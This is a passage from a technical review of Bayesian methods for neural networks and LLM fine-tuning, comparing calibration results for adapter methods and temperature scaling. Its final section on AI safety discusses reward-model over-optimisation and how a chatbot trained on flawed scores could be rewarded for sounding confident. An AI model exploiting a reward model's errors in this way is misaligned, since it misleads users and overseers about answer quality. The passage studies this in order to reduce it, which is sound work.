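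The amount of computation depends on which correlations the method tracks. Tracking all of them in a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs takes about 69 billion operations, compared with 262,144 multiplications in an ordinary pass. Treating all the weights and units as independent keeps the computation proportional to that of an ordinary pass. Li and colleagues say this adds little or no time, but Wieczorek and colleagues found that the same method took 2.0 to 2.6 times as long as one draw. In transformers, Li and colleagues ignore the uncertainty in the weights that determine which tokens attend to which, and keep it only in the values that the tokens pass on.

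Another drawback of tangents is that they leave every mean as it would be in a network with the mean weights, so only the final variance reflects uncertainty. Wieczorek and colleagues' method, calibrated variance propagation (CVP), therefore uses exact formulas for the nonlinearities. It also changes how normalisation layers are treated. These layers divide their inputs by a measure of how widely those inputs vary, and CVP adds the inputs' average uncertainty to that measure, so that uncertain inputs shrink. Finally, CVP multiplies the variances at selected layers by constants that it fits on held-out data, much as temperature scaling fits T.

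The table compares the options for networks trained with IVON. Time is relative to one weight draw.

| Network and data | Prediction | Time | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Mean weights | 1.0 | 77.2 | 0.89 | 0.035 |
| | Mean weights, temperature scaling | 1.0 | 77.2 | 0.88 | 0.013 |
| | 2 draws | 2.0 | 76.4 | 0.91 | 0.012 |
| | 4 draws | 4.0 | 76.9 | 0.89 | 0.016 |
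| | Tangents (Li and colleagues) | 2.6 | 77.2 | 0.88 | 0.014 |
| | CVP | 2.9 | 77.5 | 0.86 | 0.014 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Mean weights | 0.9 | 87.2 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| | Mean weights, temperature scaling | 0.9 | 87.2 | 0.47 | 0.028 |
| | 2 draws | 2.0 | 87.0 | 0.49 | 0.027 |
| | 4 draws | 4.0 | 87.5 | 0.46 | 0.020 |
| | Tangents (Li and colleagues) | 2.3 | 87.2 | 0.48 | 0.030 |
| | CVP | 2.6 | 88.1 | 0.42 | 0.019 |

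CVP had better accuracy and NLL than four draws on both datasets and took less time. On ImageNet, its NLL of 0.86 is about the same as the 0.869 that Shen and colleagues got from 64 draws, with less than a twentieth of the computation. In the earlier break-even calculation, IVON with CVP would need less computation than the five-network ensemble for any number of predictions.

For calibration alone, however, temperature scaling is hard to beat. On ImageNet it gave an ECE of 0.013 in a single pass, slightly better than CVP and clearly better than 64 draws. The extra computation improved NLL by about 0.02 nats. On CIFAR-100, though, CVP was better on every score.

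Wieczorek and colleagues also measured the share of inputs a network could classify with an error rate of at most 0.5% after setting aside its least confident predictions. On CIFAR-100, this share was 37% with temperature scaling and 45% with either four draws or CVP. On ImageNet, it was 10.2% with temperature scaling and 10.8% with CVP, a difference about as large as the measurement uncertainty. A system that passes doubtful cases to a person may therefore benefit from the Bayesian treatment even where ECE shows no improvement, though not on every dataset.

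Closed-form prediction needs a fitted Gaussian, so it cannot speed up a deep ensemble or a set of Markov chain samples. It also relies on independence assumptions that do not hold in real networks, which is why CVP needs fitted constants. Those constants are fitted to familiar data and may not suit shifted inputs.

### Hardware that supplies the randomness

In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) built closed-form prediction into a compiler for ARM processors, the kind found in phones and many embedded devices, where computing power is limited. The compiled version ran several orders of magnitude faster than a simple implementation that samples weights. Replacing a hundred sampled passes with one closed-form pass that takes three times as long would make prediction only about 33 times faster, so much of the speed-up must come from the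 optimised code or from a slow baseline.

The fastest method in Klein's comparison was an ensemble in the last layer only. Its members share the rest of the network, and a penalty during training pushes their predictions apart. Each extra member adds very little computation, but if the shared features do not distinguish two inputs, the members disagree equally on both.

A more radical option is to sample from physical noise. A conventional processor has to compute every random number, but light from a chaotic source fluctuates in intensity without any computation. Klein describes a photonic prototype that gets its randomness from these fluctuations and uses an encoding to set how strongly each signal varies. The researchers had to design the network around the device's limits and include a model of its noise in training.

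Such a chip takes less time and energy per pass, but it still has to process an input several times to obtain several draws. In its April 2026 overview, Heidelberg University still describes probabilistic hardware as an emerging direction. It also warns that compressing a network to fit a small device can make previously reliable uncertainty estimates unreliable. Developers therefore need to measure calibration again on the device, since results from a research machine may not hold there.

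## Whether the methods work for large language models

Most of the networks compared so far had fewer than 100 million weights. Language models have billions, and each sample from a distribution over all of those weights is another full copy of the model to generate and run. Few groups can afford to train every weight even once. Researchers have therefore mostly fitted a distribution over the small set of weights that fine-tuning changes.

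### A distribution over the adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) adapted a model with 7 billion weights by training only 4.48 million. Ten draws of an adapter that size take about 180 megabytes at four bytes per number, whereas ten copies of the whole model would take 140 gigabytes even at two bytes per number.

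Fine-tuning also tends to harm calibration. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated but often become overconfident when fine-tuned on a narrow task. The training sets can be tiny. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) trained their 7-billion-weight models for 5,000 steps with four questions per step. Their smallest dataset has 640 questions, so the model saw each one about 31 times.

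The drawback is that a distribution over the adapter treats the pretrained weights as certain. If those weights encode the wrong date for a battle, every model drawn from the distribution may repeat the error. Disagreement among the draws reflects only the uncertainty about the adapter that remains after fine-tuning, and leaves out uncertainty about the pretrained weights.

### Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and IVON-LoRA

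Yang and colleagues' Laplace-LoRA (2024) leaves fine-tuning unchanged. Afterwards it estimates the curvature of the loss with respect to the adapter weights, using KFAC, and fits a Gaussian with covariance Σ around the trained values. To predict, it treats the answer scores as linear in the adapter weights. If J holds the derivative of every score with respect to every adapter weight, the scores have covariance

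J Σ Jᵀ.

This takes another pass through the training data, and a backward pass through the model for each prediction. Lin and colleagues found that training took 12% longer than with ordinary LoRA, and prediction took 4.4 times as long. For a question with four possible answers, J has about 18 million entries. For free text, with perhaps 100,000 possible next tokens, it would have about 450 billion. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* that this size can be prohibitive for ordinary next-token prediction.

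BLoB, which Wang and colleagues introduced in the same year, applies Bayes by Backprop during fine-tuning. Each entry of A has a mean and a standard deviation, while B has single values:

W = W₀ + B(A_mean + A_sd · ε),

where ε is fresh noise for each entry. B starts at zero, so the noise has no effect at first and gains influence as B grows. A variant of Flipout varies the noise between the examples in a mini-batch. BLoB trains about 40% more numbers than LoRA. In the timings of Lin and colleagues, training took 11% longer, and predicting with four draws took 6.3 times as long as one ordinary pass. Four passes should take only about four times as long, so better code could probably reduce this.

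Cong and colleagues' method, IVON-LoRA, replaces AdamW with IVON and fits a Gaussian over both A and B. On one graphics card, the forward and backward passes took 167 milliseconds per step. Sampling the weights added 1.0 milliseconds and IVON's update added 0.5, an overhead of less than 1%. After training, the method zeroes the 10% of each matrix's entries that have the largest variances, on the reasoning that the data hardly constrain them. This pruning improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is flawed because the product of two Gaussian matrices is not Gaussian, so the distribution over the actual change in W has a different shape from the one assumed for A and B.

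IVON's fitted widths may also depend more on their initial setting than on the data. Venkatkrishna and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 with IVON on about two million examples before their reinforcement learning runs. At the end of fine-tuning, fewer than 8% of the curvature estimates differed from their initial values by more than 10%, so nearly every weight had almost the same amount of noise. The widths still mattered during reinforcement learning, where replacing them with fixed, equal noise of the same overall size made the results worse than training without noise.

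### Fewer random numbers, or no extra training

ScalaBL, the method of Samplawski and colleagues, puts a short random vector s between the two adapter matrices:

W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

At rank 8, s has eight entries, each with a mean and a standard deviation, so each draw strengthens or weakens eight learned directions. This adds 16 numbers per adapted matrix, compared with 28,672 for BLoB in a model whose layers have 3,584 inputs. ScalaBL adds about 1,000 numbers in total to a 7-billion-weight model, and Samplawski and colleagues report calibration competitive with the earlier methods. They also applied it to a model with 32 billion weights, over four times as many as in earlier work on Bayesian adapters.

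The concern that BLoB's extra parameters could create a memory bottleneck seems overstated. The two million additional parameters take up 8 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model, and Lin and colleagues measured no increase in peak memory with BLoB. ScalaBL's small size is more useful for storing or sending many adapters.

Shi and colleagues' training-free Bayesianization, or TFB (2025), starts from an already trained adapter. It adds Gaussian noise of a simple form and searches for the largest amount that does not markedly reduce performance. The search needs only forward passes. Unlike Laplace-LoRA, TFB does not use curvature to decide which weights are uncertain.

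Bayesian-LoRA generates each of A and B from its own small random matrix (9 × 9 in the main experiments) and learns how to expand that matrix to full size. Before the expansion, a normalising flow, which is an invertible function with trained parameters, transforms the Gaussian over the small matrix into a more flexible distribution. The method adds 0.42 million parameters and increases training time by 23% and peak memory by 0.3%. Predictions take 1.5 times as long with two draws and 2.8 times as long with four. On one dataset, removing the flow lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 79.0% but barely changed the calibration error (ECE).

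### Six multiple-choice tests on Llama-3.2-3B

Cong and colleagues compared three of these methods on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights. They used six sets of questions: two sizes of WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to; three sets of school science questions; and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. In such tests, researchers usually take the model's next-token probabilities for the permitted answers and rescale them to add up to 1, which turns the language model into a classifier. The table gives averages over the six sets.

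| Llama-3.2-3B | Prediction | Accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | One set of weights | 79.5 | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| BLoB | Mean weights | 80.1 | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| IVON-LoRA | Mean weights | 80.8 | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| Laplace-LoRA, diagonal | Linearised | 76.4 | 0.199 | 0.69 |
| Laplace-LoRA, KFAC | Linearised | 79.2 | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| BLoB | 10 draws | 78.4 | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA | 10 draws | 80.7 | 0.101 | 0.65 |

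BLoB has the best ECE and NLL, but it is 1.7 percentage points less accurate with ten draws than with its mean weights. IVON-LoRA is the most accurate but less well calibrated than BLoB. Its figures include the pruning step, which the other methods did not get, so they do not isolate the effect of the variational training. Much of the improvement in ECE does not require draws, since the mean weights from both BLoB and IVON-LoRA are far better calibrated than AdamW's.

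The AdamW baseline is very bad. Its NLL on the smaller WinoGrande set was 3.27, while giving both answers 50% every time would score 0.69. IVON-LoRA's draws scored 1.04, which is still worse than 0.69, while BLoB scored 0.67 and Laplace-LoRA 0.60. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples made the AdamW models far too confident, and almost anything that lowered their confidence would help.

Cong and colleagues also tested adapters trained on one of the science sets on college-level chemistry, physics, biology, computer science and mathematics. AdamW's ECE rose to 0.342, while KFAC Laplace, BLoB and IVON-LoRA stayed near 0.12. Accuracy was only about 40% for every method. The Bayesian methods reduced overconfidence, but their probabilities were hardly more informative than a uniform guess: their NLLs were between 1.27 and 1.37, compared with 1.39 for giving four answers equal probability. Diagonal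 Laplace, which had the worst ECE on familiar questions, had the best here at 0.084, probably because it makes the model unsure of everything.

### Temperature scaling, early stopping and ensembles of adapters

That comparison leaves out temperature scaling. Lin and colleagues included it in their tests of Llama-2-7B on the same six sets of questions. The table gives their results, averaged over the sets.

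| Llama-2-7B | Accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 75.9 | 0.180 | 1.42 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.6 | 0.173 | 1.31 | 4 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 75.7 | 0.152 | 1.06 | 3 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7 | 0.064 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1 | 0.048 | 0.57 | 4.4 |
| BLoB | 77.6 | 0.051 | 0.53 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 78.0 | 0.050 | 0.56 | 2.8 |

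(BLoB's scores come from ten draws, but its timing is for four.)

Temperature scaling achieves about 90% of the reduction in ECE that Bayesian-LoRA does, with one fitted parameter and one forward pass. Bayesian-LoRA's ECE is still 0.014 lower, and its accuracy is about two percentage points higher. Temperature scaling cannot improve accuracy, so the accuracy gain may be the better reason to use BLoB or Bayesian-LoRA on tasks like these.

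Some of the baseline figures are suspect. On the smaller WinoGrande set, accuracy is 68% for ordinary LoRA and 67% with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling cannot change which of two answers is more likely, so the two rows must come from different runs. Lin and colleagues also state that every method used the checkpoint with the lowest validation NLL, yet ordinary LoRA has an NLL of 2.75 on that set. A run stopped after a few steps should score close to 0.69, the NLL from giving both answers equal probability. It seems unlikely that early stopping worked as described for this baseline, so the table probably understates how well ordinary LoRA performs with sensible stopping.

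Label smoothing is another possible confound. Lin and colleagues trained with targets that spread a tenth of the probability equally across all answers, which by itself discourages extreme confidence. One of their tests counts against this explanation. On one of the science sets, a version of Bayesian-LoRA with almost no randomness had an ECE of 0.098, the same as ordinary LoRA, while the full version had 0.057. If they trained both versions with the same smoothing, the randomness caused the improvement.

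Distribution shift should be a harder test for temperature scaling. The same study trained adapters on science questions and tested them on questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. Average ECE was 0.355 for ordinary LoRA, 0.192 for BLoB, 0.182 with temperature scaling, 0.172 for Laplace-LoRA and 0.152 for Bayesian-LoRA. Bayesian-LoRA did best, but the ECE with temperature scaling varied by about 0.055 between runs on each subject, and there were only three runs.

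Small ensembles of adapters have done poorly. According to Samplawski and colleagues, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout improved uncertainty estimates only marginally in the papers on Laplace-LoRA and BLoB. The checkpoint ensemble in the table, which averages three snapshots from one training run, fits this pattern, as does Seligmann and colleagues' finding that ensembles helped little with fine-tuned large language models. One likely reason is that all the adapters start from the same pretrained network and stay close to it, as networks that branch late in training do. Another is that every member overfits the same few hundred examples. A fairer comparison would include an ensemble of adapters with a temperature fitted to its averaged predictions, which neither table contains. JUCAL's results on text classification suggest that such an ensemble could perform well.

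### Larger models and sampled layers

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models on competition mathematics. One has 14 billion weights, and the other is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. For both, they measured ECE and NLL on the chain of thought, the working that precedes the answer.

| Mathematics problems | Method | Answer accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL |
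|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.8 | 0.122 | 2.17 |
| | Temperature scaling | 49.9 | 0.107 | 1.96 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 49.8 | 0.071 | 0.81 |
| | BLoB | 47.2 | 0.084 | 1.21 |
| | Bayesian-LoRA | 51.1 | 0.058 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.8 | 0.090 | 1.10 |
| | Temperature scaling | 61.7 | 0.089 | 1.02 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 61.8 | 0.071 | 0.90 |
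| | BLoB | 60.4 | 0.072 | 0.99 |
| | Bayesian-LoRA | 61.9 | 0.063 | 0.72 |

Bayesian adapters had their best results against temperature scaling in this test, because temperature scaling achieved little. That is puzzling, since NLL fell by three quarters on the smaller model while accuracy rose by barely a point. This pattern usually means that the baseline was badly overconfident, and a single temperature normally corrects most of that. The improvement was smaller on the larger model, but two models are too few to tell whether size was the reason.

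Researchers have also applied Markov chain sampling to language models, in a limited form. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, fine-tuned only the last attention layer of Llama 3, which has 218 million of the model's 8 billion weights. They ran ten SGHMC chains in parallel on science textbooks and kept the final weights of each. Ten copies of that layer take up about 4.4 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the earlier layers need to run only once for all ten.

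They removed the last word from 100 scientific statements and asked the model to supply it, first in English and then in Samoan, which the textbooks did not contain. Measured by total entropy, a Samoan statement received higher uncertainty than an English one 80% of the time for a single network trained with SGD and 90% of the time for the ten sampled copies. Using only the disagreement between the copies, a measure that a single network can't provide, raised this to 95%. But on the English statements the copies had a loss of 4.4, slightly worse than the single network's 4.20.

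Sommer and Rügamer cite this result as evidence that sampling works for language models. That evidence is limited because the test did not include an ensemble of ten networks trained with plain SGD. Duffield and colleagues note that the noise SGHMC adds becomes very small on large datasets, so their chains resemble a deep ensemble. Ten draws from one chain did not improve the epistemic estimates, which they attribute to the chain staying in one region of the posterior. The benefit may therefore come from having ten separate runs rather than from the sampling.

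### Uncertainty about words and about meaning

A multiple-choice question has a fixed list of single-token answers, but in open-ended text the same answer can be worded in many ways. Rudner and Toner give the example of asking for the capital of France, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct. If a model gives these replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy over replies is 1.03 nats, even though all the probability is on the same answer.

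Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy in 2023 as a measure of uncertainty about meaning. The method samples many replies, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. In the example, the semantic entropy is zero. The method needs only one set of weights, but it also needs a reliable way to decide whether two replies mean the same thing.

Measuring disagreement between weight draws, instead of total entropy, removes part of the problem. If every draw gives the three wordings the same probabilities, the disagreement is zero, however high the total entropy. But draws can also differ in wording alone. If one draw gives "Paris" 90% and "It's Paris" 10%, and another has these reversed, their disagreement is 0.37 nats, more than in the worked average at the start, even though both answers are correct. Disagreement can also understate uncertainty about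 the fact, because all draws may give high probability to the opening "The capital of Australia is" and differ only on the name of the city.

Good calibration on single tokens does not guarantee good calibration on whole answers. On passages from Wikipedia, Lin and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA had an ECE of only 0.015 for the next token, which left little to correct, and Bayesian-LoRA lowered it to 0.014. But small errors compound across tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 99% when 98% would be right, it gives the whole sequence 61% instead of 36%.

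Mathematics is an easier case, because two solutions agree if their final numbers match. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on school word problems, sampled 32 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy was 66.9% with AdamW, 68.3% with IVON's mean weights, and 68.7% with eight solutions from each of four weight draws. The improvement grew with more draws, reaching 3.7 points with 512 solutions. Weight draws can therefore help with longer text, but the experiment measured accuracy, not whether an answer's share of the votes matched its chance of being right. Essays, medical advice and reports have no final number to compare, and the multiple-choice results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work there.

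### Whether large models need Bayesian methods

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, argue that Bayesian methods do work for large language models. In their opening example, chat assistants based on GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered a question about a chemical formula, written as a line of text, wrongly and with great confidence, although the formula stands for sulphuric acid and is easy to look up. They argue that Bayesian methods could reduce such errors, let a system pass uncertain cases to a person, and make better use of small datasets, which are common in fine-tuning.

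The example demonstrates the problem but doesn't show that adapter methods would fix it, because they treat what the model learned in pretraining as certain, and knowledge of chemical notation comes mostly from pretraining. Papamarkou and colleagues describe Bayesian approaches to language models as relatively unexplored and say that the field needs more meaningful applications to get beyond proof of concept. They also accept that if estimating uncertainty takes more computation than ordinary training, it might be more prudent to spend the money on making the model more accurate.

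Rudner and Toner's brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published the same year, is more cautious. Its summary calls Bayesian inference "difficult to use for most large neural networks commonly used today". Rudner and Toner do not expect any method to be a perfect solution for language generation, because nobody can anticipate every distribution shift. Rudner co-wrote both papers, and their positions are closer than they sound, because a method can provide something large models lack and still be hard for engineers to use.

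Work since 2024 has mostly overcome the difficulty of applying Bayesian methods to large language models, at least for adapters. IVON-LoRA and Bayesian-LoRA add at most about a quarter to training time and can predict in one pass with their mean weights. The need for these methods is less certain, since temperature scaling does nearly as well on multiple-choice questions and no adapter method accounts for uncertainty in what the model learned in pretraining. Someone who can use a model only through a company's interface cannot fit a distribution over its weights and has to work with its answers.

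### Uses in AI safety

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The post *neural uncertainty estimation for alignment* considers a similar network that rates how good a situation is by human values. It lists three uses for error bars on these ratings: choosing which cases to ask people about, detecting unfamiliar inputs, and correcting for the optimiser's curse.

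The curse arises because the answer with the highest score tends to be one that the reward model has overrated. Suppose 16 answers are equally good, and the reward model scores each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest score is too high by 1.8 on average. The more answers one samples, or the longer one trains against the scores, the more the result reflects the reward model's errors rather than real quality.

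A reward model with a distribution over its weights can discount doubtful scores, for instance by subtracting one standard deviation. An answer that scores 2.0 ± 1.5 then counts as 0.5 and loses to one that scores 1.5 ± 0.2, which counts as 1.3. The discount can change which answer wins only if the standard deviation differs between answers. Yang and colleagues built a Bayesian reward model using a Laplace approximation over LoRA weights. They reported in 2024 that its uncertainty estimates reduced over-optimisation when they selected the best of many sampled answers. Papamarkou and colleagues list this model among the few Bayesian methods for language models.

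Adapter methods suit reward models better than chatbots because a reward model outputs one number, so the matrix J in Laplace-LoRA has a single row. The same is true of guard models, classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. Lin and colleagues cite a study of guard models as part of the evidence that fine-tuning makes models overconfident, and they suggest sending low-confidence cases to a larger model or a separate checker. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used weight draws in reinforcement learning, but their rewards came from a program that checked the answers, not from a reward model, so there was no uncertain score to discount.

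In all these uses, the danger is an error that every draw shares. If the people who labelled the training data consistently preferred confident-sounding answers, every draw of the reward model learns that preference, so the draws agree and the discount is close to zero. Training a chatbot on those scores would still reward it for sounding confident.
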